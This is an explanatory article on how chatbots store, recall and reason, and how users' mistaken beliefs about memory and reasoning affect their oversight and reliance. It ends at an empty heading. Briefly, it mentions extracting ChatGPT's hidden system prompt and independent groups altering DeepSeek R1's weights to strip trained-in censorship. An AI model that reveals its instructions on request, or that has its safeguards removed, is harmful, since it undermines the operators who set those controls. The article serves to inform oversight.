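# How users' mistaken beliefs about AI memory and reasoning distort human oversight

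## How a chatbot stores, recalls and reasons, and what an overseer must judge

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini put an LLM behind a chat window and connect it to other software, such as a search engine. People use them to draft contracts, summarise medical notes and write code. An overseer is anyone who must accept, correct or reject what an AI system produces or proposes to do, such as a hospital consultant reviewing a draft discharge letter or a student deciding whether to use a homework answer.

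Overseers can rarely redo all of a chatbot's work, since that would defeat the purpose of using it. They check some things and let others through, based partly on what they believe about the chatbot, such as that it looked up a figure or still has last week's instructions. Some of these beliefs are false, and which ones are false depends on what each product does.

### From prompt to reply

Suppose a user types "The Colosseum is in the city of". The software first splits this text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that one of Meta's Llama models needs four tokens for "Colosseum" alone. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers at each position using information from earlier positions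 in the text, never later ones. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Here, "Rome" gets the highest probability. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one, so a 500-token reply takes 500 runs.

The product can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, with settings that make less probable tokens more or less likely to be drawn. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the particular sample a user sees. Two people can ask the same question and get different answers. Repetition is also weak evidence of truth, because if training left the model with a strong tendency towards a wrong answer, asking three times will probably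 produce that answer three times.

According to Lincroft and colleagues, each run can use only the model's weights and the text in the prompt. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. Developers first adjust them so that the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, then adjust them further using example conversations and human ratings of replies. After that, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. Anything else that seems to be "in" the chatbot, such as a user's name or yesterday's news, has to reach the model as text.

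### Three places where information can sit

Lin sorts what people loosely call a chatbot's memory into three layers, and most confusion about recall comes from running them together.

| Place | Who writes to it | How long it lasts | When it affects a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in the weights | The developer, through training | Until the developer trains or releases another version | Always |
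| Context (the text the model gets for the current reply) | The product, which assembles it from instructions, the conversation, documents and tool results | For one reply; the product assembles it afresh for the next | Whenever the material fits within the length limit |
| Product memory (notes, logs and profiles outside the model) | The user, by asking for something to be saved, or the product, in the background | Until someone deletes it or the product revises it | Only when the product copies some of it into the context |

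A chatbot's weights store a lossy compression of its training data. Models can reproduce some passages word for word, especially boilerplate and famous texts, but most of what they generate recombines patterns from many sources. A typical sentence therefore has no single source document that an overseer could ask to see.

A chatbot can continue a conversation because the product resends the earlier turns with each new message as part of the model's context. The model itself doesn't retain them. When the conversation outgrows the context limit, the product has to drop or shorten something. The user can still scroll up and read the lost part, but the model can no longer use it, and the interface may not indicate this.

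Product memory is the layer that has changed most. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new ChatGPT memory system, describes these changes. From April 2024, ChatGPT could save notes during a conversation, mostly when the user gave a strong cue, such as explicitly asking it to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without being asked. The 2026 version builds on that process and revises entries as time passes, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July is later changed to record that they went.

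A user can inspect only some of what ChatGPT draws on for a reply. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on the plan and region. ChatGPT doesn't search the history for every reply. The summary that users can open leaves things out, and the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor that shaped it. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a note the product made from it. So an overseer often can't tell from the settings page exactly what went into the context for a given answer.

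A conversation can affect a model's weights only through a separate, later round of training. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves a particular setting on, but by default it doesn't use chats from business and education workspaces. Correcting ChatGPT therefore doesn't change the model the user is talking to. The correction could conceivably have some influence on a later model, but the user has no way to tell.

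### What tools add

Besides messages for the user, a model can output a search query or a short program in a format that the product recognises as a request. The product then runs the search or code and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Lin describes this as a closed loop, in which the results of each action feed into the next prompt.

Access to outside information can greatly improve accuracy even though the model itself stays the same. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connected an older OpenAI model to public genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, against 0.00 to 0.44 for models without such tools. On another test, of questions about current facts, adding search results to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by between 32.6 and 49.0 per cent. Both models are old now, so the scores are a poor guide to today's products, but they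 show that how well a model does a task depends on what it has access to.

Search gives a chatbot information that its training data missed or that appeared later. Code execution passes a calculation to ordinary software, which does arithmetic exactly. Either can still lead to a wrong answer, since a search can return a bad page and a program can compute the wrong thing. Both also help only when the chatbot actually uses them, and it can write "I checked the latest figures" without having searched. If the product shows a log of tool calls, the log is better evidence of a search than the chatbot's statement.

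### Reasoning text and reasoning summaries

Many current models generate intermediate text before the answer, known as reasoning text, a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. The model produces this text token by token, like all its output, and each new token goes back into the context, so the reasoning text can influence the answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for its Claude models, describes text that restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide to its models as of mid-2026, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and in its sample record 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning.

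Most users never see the raw reasoning text. They may see a reasoning summary, a shorter version written for display. Anthropic never returns the raw text to developers, and a separate model writes the summary. Its newer models return no reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and offers optional summaries. Some other AI companies make the raw text available. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in its experiment for this reason.

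When a user asks, "Why did you say that?", the model generates a new piece of text, a self-explanation, from whatever the context holds at that moment. The context may not include the original reasoning. In the multi-step example in OpenAI's guide, the product carries the questions and answers forward but discards the reasoning tokens. In Anthropic's system, developers pass back an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. An explanation on an overseer's screen could therefore be reasoning text, another model's summary of it, or an account composed after the fact, and any of these may not match what actually produced the answer.

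### Folk theories, mental models and misconceptions

A chat window shows very little of this machinery, so people come up with their own explanations. A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a system works that guides how a person uses it. Examples include "it's just autocomplete" and "it learns from our chats". Lin, who sorts the common errors about LLMs into six types, insists that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the person who holds it. A machine-learning researcher can know the technical account and still rely on a slogan when deciding whether to trust a paragraph.

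A mental model is more specific. It is a person's working picture of a particular system, which they use to predict what the system will do. Researchers often treat the two terms as synonyms, and *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) does so too. It also cites an interview finding by Rapp and colleagues on how mental models can affect people's reactions when a chatbot produces nonsense. People with a computing background or long experience of LLMs took the nonsense for an error and carried on, while novices thought the machine had produced it of its own accord and found it uncanny.

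A misconception is a belief about a system that is false of the product in use at the time. Because products change, a belief that was once accurate can become a misconception. "ChatGPT carries nothing over from one chat to the next" was a fair description before April 2024, but it is wrong today for anyone with memory switched on. Someone who gave that answer in an early survey may have been right, but would have a misconception if they still believed it now. Similarly, whether it is a misconception that a chatbot can't do long multiplication depends on whether that particular chatbot can run code.

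### From belief to acceptance

Any harm a false belief does to oversight comes through the overseer's expectations about where the system will be right or wrong. These expectations determine where the overseer puts effort into checking, and the checking determines what gets accepted. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), on long-term use of LLMs, supports the first steps in this sequence. It describes mental models as assumptions about what a system knows and how it will fail, which users build their strategies on. A participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that memory "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues", and users who believe this open a new chat to reset a system that has got stuck.

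Suppose a manager tells a chatbot on Monday never to quote a price without tax, and believes it has learned the rule. On Thursday, the manager has it draft a quotation in a new chat, assumes the draft follows the rule, reads it only for tone, and sends it. The new chat includes the rule only if the product's memory feature carried it over, which the manager didn't check.

One can put the decision in rough arithmetic. A check is worth making when

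*p × d × L > c*

where *p* is the overseer's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *c* is the cost of checking. Say a wrong quotation costs €500, checking takes €10 worth of time, and a check catches 80 per cent of errors. If the manager puts the chance of an error at 1 per cent, the check is worth €4 and it is sensible to skip it. If the true chance is 20 per cent, the check is worth €80. The manager has reasoned correctly from a bad value of *p*. It can go wrong in the other direction too, when an overseer who overestimates *p* spends an afternoon re-deriving correct results, or throws them out unread.

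*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) draws on research into how people evaluate information for the view that checking depends on its value, the effort it takes and the stakes, though people rarely weigh these explicitly. The paper also examines 368,644 cases, from two collections of real conversations, in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users visibly asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of them. The figure leaves out anyone who checked elsewhere without saying so, and people who chose to share their conversations may not be typical. Still, it suggests that most claims go unchallenged in the chat itself, so it matters a lot which ones users choose to question.

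Each link in the chain needs its own evidence, and researchers don't always supply it. Interviews and surveys can establish that people hold a belief. An experiment that shows reasoning text to only one of two groups can establish that the text changes which answers people accept. Neither method establishes that the belief causes the acceptance. Readers might accept more answers with reasoning text attached because they take it for a record of the machine's work, because it is long and fluent, or because it contains a good argument. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change the belief, keep the display the same, and measure what people accept. Some overseers will also act the same way whatever they believe. For example, a hospital rule may force a pharmacist to verify every dose, and a deadline may stop a well-informed editor from verifying anything.

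European law relies on something like this chain. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as currently published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that high-risk systems reach their users in a form that lets human overseers understand the system's capacities and limitations. It must also let them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under the product-safety laws in Annex I. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

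### Measuring reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is what a person does with its output. Either can exist without the other. For example, a translator who distrusts a chatbot may still use its draft to meet a client's deadline. Questionnaires can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires observing people's decisions.

Several common measures of reliance record only how far people follow the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two. Switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a scale. If someone estimates 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150, the weight of advice is 0.5. Whether moving was wise depends on how accurate the AI's estimate was, which the measure doesn't record. A review of the field's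 measures, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), makes the same criticism, and counts 13 studies that measured over-reliance separately and 8 that measured under-reliance.

Those two, with a third from Palod and colleagues, do take correctness into account:

- Over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- Under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers
- False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

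Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. One overseer accepts them all. Another rejects 30, of which 5 are wrong. For comparison, the table also includes an overseer who rejects 30 answers at random (average results) and one who rejects all 100.

| Overseer | Correct decisions | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 100% | 0% | 10% |
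| Rejects 30, of which 5 are wrong | 70 | 50% | 28% | 7% |
| Rejects 30 at random | 66 | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 0% | 100% | undefined |

Counting correct decisions can favor an overseer who checks nothing. If a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, an overseer who approves them all makes 90 correct decisions but catches none of the 10 errors. An overseer who rejects 30 answers and catches 5 of the errors makes only 70 correct decisions, because the other 25 rejected answers were good. Rejecting 30 answers at random would catch 3 errors on average, so this overseer has some discrimination, meaning an ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, but not much.

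False trust can also mislead as a measure. Palod and colleagues point out that a user who judges every answer to be wrong will have the lowest false trust, though nobody would want that behaviour (strictly, the fraction becomes zero divided by zero). False trust also depends on the system's accuracy. If the overseer who rejected 30 used a worse system, right only half the time, and accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, false trust would rise from 7 per cent to about 41 per cent. Palod and colleagues deliberately showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, because false trust is rare with a nearly perfect system whatever people do. Their percentages therefore can't be applied to a product that is right 95 per cent of the time.

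The choice between the first two overseers depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The first accepts everything and lets 10 errors through. The second rejects 30 answers, which lets 5 errors through and wastes 25 good answers. Leaving aside the time spent checking, the second is better only if a missed error does more than five times as much harm as a wasted good answer. That is surely true for drug doses but probably not for suggested email subject lines.

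## What the public and professionals believe about how models work

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI system does when given a prompt. The sample was weighted to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. The institute wrote mainly about attitudes to AI but released the full dataset, and the education researcher Punya Mishra analysed the questions about mechanism in *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

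| What the system does | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Relies on a person in the background to write each answer | 6% |

Only next-word prediction matches how an LLM produces text. Using chatbots seems to teach people little about this, since 27 per cent of regular users chose it and 44 per cent chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. Asked how AI systems learn to write, 39 per cent of people knew that they "read" huge amounts of text, 33 per cent thought programmers had written down rules, and 23 per cent thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Graduates and frequent users did better on this question, while older people leaned towards the programmers' rules. People who know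 about the training can still believe the database theory, since they may well suppose that the model kept a copy of what it read and consults it.

The four shares add up to 100 per cent, so they include no "don't know" answers. Some of the 42 per cent of the sample who had never used a chatbot were probably guessing. If guessers ruled out the hidden human and chose evenly among the other three answers, they could make up as much as 63 per cent of the sample, three times the 21 per cent who chose the script. In that extreme case, 24 per cent of the sample would have chosen the database without guessing, and only 7 per cent would have chosen next-word prediction without guessing. So the database theory is common, but probably fewer than 45 per cent actually hold it. The wording may also have pushed people towards that answer. Some chatbots could already search the web by then, and a user who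 had watched one do so would find no closer description on the list.

Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, report a Pew Research Center estimate that 49 per cent of US adults had used a chatbot, up from 33 per cent in 2024. The Searchlight data from a year earlier implied a higher figure, 58 per cent. The Searchlight sample may over-represent chatbot users, or the two surveys may have defined use differently.

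Mishra argues that people who think the AI is looking up verified facts will probably trust it too much. This is plausible, but the pollsters didn't measure whether people accepted the AI's answers. When they asked what "hallucination" means, 51 per cent knew that it refers to AI making things up and 21 per cent thought it meant the AI creates images in its mind, though this question is partly a test of vocabulary. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports another US survey, of 1,503 people in May 2025, in which 70 per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Databases contain errors too, so someone can believe the AI looks up facts in one and still check its answers.

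### Students who hold two theories at once

*GenAI-101* (Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi, 2025) measured beliefs and expectations in the same people. Between March and May 2024, the researchers gave 568 US undergraduates 14 multiple-choice questions about LLMs, mostly about how they work and where they fail, and 17 questions about how likely a chatbot was to get a particular task right. They then ran each task five times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's chatbot. They counted a student as overestimating the chatbots on a task if the student's rating was more than one point above the chatbots' measured performance on a five-point scale.

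Most students overestimated more often than they underestimated. Students outside science and technology overestimated on 36.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 31.5 per cent for students in those fields. Computer science students underestimated on 15.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 11.7 per cent for other students. Technical education may therefore lead some students to underestimate, though this sample can't separate the effect of the education from differences in who chooses it.

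A statistical grouping of the answers put 28 per cent of the students in a cluster that combined two pictures of the machine. Their typical answers were that an LLM multiplies step by step and slips up as a person would, and that it writes code by searching a database for the best match. They also rated success "very likely" on most tasks. A survey with a single question would have made them choose between the human and the database. The two remaining clusters differed on only three of the 14 knowledge questions, yet on about half of the tasks one typically answered "very likely" and the other "likely". People with much the same theory of the mechanism can evidently differ in how much they expect from it. (The clusters are only a rough summary. One statistical criterion favoured eight of them, which the researchers thought too many.)

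Students who knew more about LLMs made better estimates, with each one-unit rise on the knowledge scale associated with a fall of about six percentage points in the share of tasks they overestimated. Frequent chatbot users knew more on average, but they overestimated slightly more than less frequent users with the same knowledge. These are correlations, and Rismanchian and colleagues don't claim to have shown that learning about LLMs caused the better estimates.

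The study also shows how quickly the correct answers to such questions can change. Among users of GPT-3.5, 44 per cent gave it a high chance of naming the winner of the 2024 Super Bowl, which it couldn't do because its training data ended earlier and it had no web access. Chatbots with web search can now answer that question. Reasoning models also write out multiplications in steps, so an answer the researchers marked as a misconception in 2024 now fairly describes some products.

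### What people draw and say

Interviews and focus groups let people describe chatbots in their own words. Li, Kim and Lou (2026) ran focus groups with lay users for *Into the black box*. The participants had folk theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what the chatbot is like and what users can expect from it, and these theories shaped how they used chatbots.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 people in the United States go through a hotel booking with Google's Gemini and with ChatGPT, stopping before they submitted it. The participants then drew where their information had gone. The drawings concern the flow of data, not the generation of text, but they show how differently people can understand the same screen. For Gemini, the researchers found four roles:

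- **Key player (4 people).** Gemini collects the details, passes them to Google and handles the booking. Trust in Google didn't carry over to Gemini.
- **Medium (4 people).** Gemini is a window through which Google does the work. Trust in Google did carry over.
- **Representation (4 people).** Gemini simply is Google.
- **Agent (9 people).** Gemini deals directly with the hotel service, and Google as a company doesn't appear in the picture.

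All 21 participants drew ChatGPT as an agent, without its parent company OpenAI, and they trusted it more and worried about it less. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to this simpler picture. With so few participants and only one product of each kind, the brands could also explain it, since ChatGPT's bookings went through Expedia, which many travellers already know.

Participants with the same mental model didn't always make the same decision, either. Two participants saw Gemini and Google as one entity and judged Gemini by Google's reputation. One was fairly comfortable giving it payment details because Google was familiar, while the other refused because of Google's record on privacy.

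### People with professional training

Five of those 21 interviewees worked in IT or software, and their drawings of Gemini fell under three of the four roles. One drew a box with a question mark for the places his data might have gone. People with technical jobs evidently don't share a common picture of a commercial product, and they can't see its internal connections any better than other users can.

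The surveys provide little information about particular professions. Mishra found that white-collar workers did better than blue-collar and service workers on the hallucination question, but that category includes both surgeons and payroll clerks. Rismanchian and colleagues leave teachers' understanding of generative AI to future research.

Lin's evidence on doctors and lawyers is about their results, so it doesn't show what they believe about how models work. In a 2024 randomised trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. The doctors using GPT-4 evidently gained little from a system that was better at the task than they were, but the scores can't show whether this was because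 they misunderstood how it works. In a follow-up trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined the two assessments. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with conventional resources, which suggests that the order of work was at least part of the reason doctors gained so little in the first trial.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted court filings with citations that an AI system had made up. The filings show that the lawyers accepted the citations, but not whether they thought the system had searched a legal database, or knew it might invent cases but didn't check them.

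### What each way of measuring can show

A forced-choice survey can estimate how common a belief is if the sample is good and the options cover what people think. It works best when the question specifies the product. Lincroft and colleagues do this in a test item about a chatbot that "cannot search the web or use other lookup tools" and gives a correct answer. One wrong option is that the model looked the answer up in an internal database. The Searchlight question didn't specify a system, so respondents had to imagine one, and some may have imagined one with search.

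It also matters whether a survey lets people say they are unsure. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a September 2025 poll of 353 US adults, in which 37 per cent said that their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47 per cent said that it doesn't, and 16 per cent weren't sure. The margin of error was 6.8 points, so the poll can't settle which view is more common, but a yes-or-no question would have forced the unsure group to pick a side.

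Many surveys don't ask people how they think models work. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that between 63 and 70 per cent trusted the accuracy of LLM-generated information at least somewhat on topics such as elections and health. A person could give that answer whether they believed the model looked up facts in a database or predicted the next word.

Open questions let people answer in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked people which technology first comes to mind when they think about AI, and sorted the replies into categories. Chatbots were the most common answer, while about one person in ten named robots or science fiction. Such short replies show what people associate with AI more than how they think it works, and learning the latter takes follow-up questions. In the drawing exercise, participants left out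 companies and drew question marks, which nobody would have thought to list as survey options. But a sample of 21 people can't be used to estimate a national percentage, and some participants may have formed their theory on the spot because a researcher asked them to draw it.

Chat logs record behaviour that nobody prompted. They can also cover hundreds of thousands of exchanges, as in Biswas and Lin's count of how often users visibly challenge a claim. But they don't record what users were thinking. A programmer who asks a chatbot to run a script it can't run probably believes that it can, though some will just be trying their luck.

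### Errors in both directions

The database theory and the belief that the system has intentions both credit it with something it lacks, but people also underestimate it. Lin's scheme of six misconceptions covers both kinds of error, and each has some truth in it.

| Misconception | What is true in it | Where it leads people wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Developers first train models to predict the next token | They dismiss what the product can do with further training and tools |
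| It is the average of the internet | Training fits the model to the patterns of a vast body of text | They take bland output as inevitable, when prompts and settings cause much of it |
| It just memorises its training data | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | They treat every output as a copy |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, while the product may store notes | They trust apparent learning too much, or assume that nothing is stored |
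| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | They expect to remove it without changing anything else |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | They read beliefs into fluent text, or write off real competence |

Under this scheme, the answer that counts as correct in the Searchlight result, guessing the next word from learned patterns, comes close to the first misconception in the table. It accurately describes a single step, but someone who takes it as a complete description may conclude that a chatbot can't do anything difficult, and reject good work. Someone who thinks of an LLM as "just autocomplete" would not expect the performance of Lin's example, PaperQA2, a system built around an LLM that finds and reads scientific papers. On a set of questions about the literature, its precision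 was 85.2 per cent, against 73.8 per cent for experts at PhD level who had internet access and up to a week.

DeepSeek R1 shows why it is a mistake to attribute all of a model's censorship to a separate filter. In the official app, separate software monitors and interrupts conversations on politically sensitive subjects. Anyone can download the weights and run the model without that software, but it still avoids some of these subjects because training built part of the censorship into the weights. Independent groups had to alter the weights to reduce that part.

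Lin's paper is conceptual and includes no survey, so it can't show how many people hold each view. Lin does look for the misconceptions in the AI policies of SAGE, an academic publisher, and two American psychology associations, as of April 2026. By Lin's reading, five of the six appear, all but the removable filter. Some of these readings are more convincing than others. SAGE and one of the associations state that LLMs can't replicate human creative and critical thinking, which is a sweeping claim for a rule about manuscripts. But the same association's warning that LLMs can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible" is true, and someone could write it without believing that LLMs are just autocomplete. Policy wording is also weak evidence of what the editors who apply it believe.

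### Where the beliefs come from

Mistaken beliefs about AI come partly from its terminology. Participants in Li and colleagues' focus groups built their theories partly by interpreting terms such as "machine learning". Taken literally, that phrase suggests a machine that keeps learning from whoever is talking to it. The fifth of Americans who thought that a hallucinating AI sees images in its mind had probably taken an unfamiliar term literally too.

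Experts supplied many of the slogans. "Stochastic parrots" began as part of a critique of very large models and their training data, and "a blurry JPEG of the web" began as an analogy with file compression. According to Lin, they became folk theories when people took them out of those arguments and used them as complete descriptions. Researchers have also contributed to the opposite error. Lin cites findings that computer science papers describe their systems in increasingly human terms, and that news coverage amplifies this.

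The chat window also shapes people's beliefs. According to *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, people bring to chatbots the habits of mind they use in conversation with one another, and a few natural-sounding replies can be enough to trigger these habits. Li and colleagues found that people also reason by analogy with familiar objects, which may help to explain why some picture a database. Most adults had used search engines for years before they met a chatbot, and both have a box to type a question into.

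Experience with an AI product can change users' beliefs about it, but doesn't always make those beliefs more accurate. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, found that users became more cautious after encountering deceptive information and more trusting once they saw the technology's advantages. A user who gets convenient answers for a month may therefore grow more trusting without learning anything about how the product generates them.

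### Changing beliefs with a five-minute video

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on whether a message about AI changes what people believe and what they accept. They made three videos, each under five minutes, with the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and basic account of how LLMs learn from data. The rest of each video used a different one of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining a complex system. The machine video explained the mechanism that generates text, the tool video described which tasks LLMs suit, and the companion video presented LLMs as possible social partners with their own intentions.

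In November 2024, 470 US adults without a background in computing watched one of the videos or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, to 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. It raised the average for a group of mostly emotional capacities, which included having intentions, to 2.15, compared with 1.62. Ratings for bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, stayed near 1. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the companion video referred to, so viewers were generalizing beyond what it said.

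An average of 2.15 out of 7 is still close to outright denial, so the video made people less sure that LLMs lack intentions and feelings without convincing many that LLMs have them. A higher rating also isn't always a bigger mistake, because "remembering things" is true of a chatbot with product memory in one sense and false in another, and the rating doesn't show which sense a person had in mind.

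Believing that LLMs have richer minds also didn't mean trusting them more. Viewers of the companion video trusted LLM output less than viewers of the tool video (4.31 versus 4.77). People who watched any of the videos gave no higher ratings on average than people who watched none, but they were more confident in their ratings, so a little information of any kind seems to have made people surer of their beliefs.

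The second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, also tested reliance. Participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether one can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with a reply from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of the replies were right, and half contradicted themselves, with every combination of the two included. The researchers counted how often the participant's final answer agreed with Theta's.

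The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities, but it did not detectably change overall reliance. Agreement with Theta was 76.6 per cent after the companion video, 75.1 after the machine video, 74.4 after the tool video and 75.8 without a video. Participants agreed with more of Theta's wrong answers (79.7 per cent) than its right ones (70.7 per cent), possibly because the questions were hard and the intuitive answers were wrong. They did notice contradictions, and agreed with 85.2 per cent of consistent replies but only 62.3 per cent of inconsistent ones.

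The machine video strengthened that last effect. Its viewers agreed with 57.1 per cent of the inconsistent replies and 87.3 per cent of the consistent ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of LLMs as machines may help people stay vigilant. In this experiment, though, inconsistent replies were as likely to be right as consistent ones, so rejecting more of them reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Participants as a whole were about 45 per cent accurate on both kinds of reply. The extra caution would help only where inconsistency is a sign of error, which is probably more often true outside the laboratory.

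A further analysis found that people who credited LLMs with more cognitive capacity also agreed with Theta more often, while emotional ratings made no detectable difference. Each extra point on the cognitive scale went with about three percentage points more agreement. The companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point, so if the link were causal, the video would add only about one and a half percentage points of agreement, far too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The absence of an overall effect therefore doesn't rule out a weak effect of belief on reliance, but the correlation doesn't establish one either. Some participants rated the capacities after working with Theta, and in the companion and tool groups they gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated them beforehand, so seeing Theta's answers evidently shaped beliefs too.

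The companion video changed the beliefs the researchers measured but barely changed acceptance. The machine video changed which replies people accepted without changing those beliefs, so it probably affected reliance in some other way. It may have done so by explaining how an LLM generates text, and the list of mental capacities wasn't designed to measure what people learned from that explanation.

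## Mistaken beliefs about what the system remembers and learns

A chatbot can remember something from an earlier conversation only if the product saves it as text and puts that text back into the context, so memory depends more on the product than on the model. ChatGPT is the best-documented case, and OpenAI has changed how its memory works twice since 2024.

### How a memory gets into a reply

The programmer Simon Willison (2024) figured out how the first version of ChatGPT's memory worked by getting ChatGPT to display the hidden instructions it receives at the start of a conversation. The instructions described a tool called "bio". When the model sent a message to this tool, the product stored the text and inserted it into the context of later conversations. The model therefore received the saved text, but not the conversation it came from.

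From 10 April 2025, ChatGPT could draw on a user's past chats as well as their saved notes. Willison (2025) pointed out in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* that only paying subscribers had this feature at first, while free accounts had only saved notes. During that period, whether a user was right to believe that ChatGPT knew only what was on their saved list depended on their type of account.

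In the June 2026 system, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming keeps revising a profile of the user between conversations. The old system kept a list of separate facts, while the new profile is continuous prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. Users can read a summary and type in corrections. Details drawn from past chats can change as the profile is updated, so OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises people to use a saved note for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind.

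OpenAI tests the system with prompts that can't be answered well without something from an earlier chat. For example, a user who once described their underwater camera asks what to buy for "my" setup, and the reply succeeds if it uses those details correctly. According to The Decoder, recall of facts rose from 41.5 per cent with the 2024 system to 67.9 per cent in 2025 and 82.8 per cent in 2026. Success at following preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 per cent. The score on questions whose right answer changes over time rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent.

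The newest system still failed on about one fact in six and more than one preference in four. OpenAI designed these tests, and they don't show how often ordinary users run into a failure. A memory that works five times in six may be harder to supervise than one that works two times in five, because users see enough successes to stop checking.

### What users think it keeps

The interviews with 18 people in China for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* centred on ChatGPT's memory feature. The participants, aged 19 to 27, had four pictures of it:

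- **A buffer for one dialogue.** The chatbot keeps track of the current conversation and loses everything when the user opens another.
- **Part of the training data.** One participant asked whether the company takes past chats, relabels them and puts them "into its model for training".
- **An active processor.** The system summarises what people tell it. One participant imagined it extracting the important points and placing them in a separate "memory".
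- **Admitted ignorance.** One participant wasn't sure that a memory function existed. Another, an AI researcher, had never used it.

Each of the first three pictures roughly fits one place where a chatbot can store information. The buffer is the context, the training data shapes the weights, and the active processor is close to product memory. People go wrong when they mistake one of these for the whole system. Someone who pictures a buffer understands the context quite well but won't expect a remark from March to affect a reply in June.

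For *AI Never Forgets* (2026), Chen, Molina and colleagues interviewed 20 ChatGPT users. These users saw ChatGPT's memory as unforgetting, detailed, accurate and free of emotion compared with human memory. Yet most of them were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what it had remembered about them. Evidently, people can believe that a system forgets nothing and still not expect it to have stored a particular remark.

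### What the notes contain

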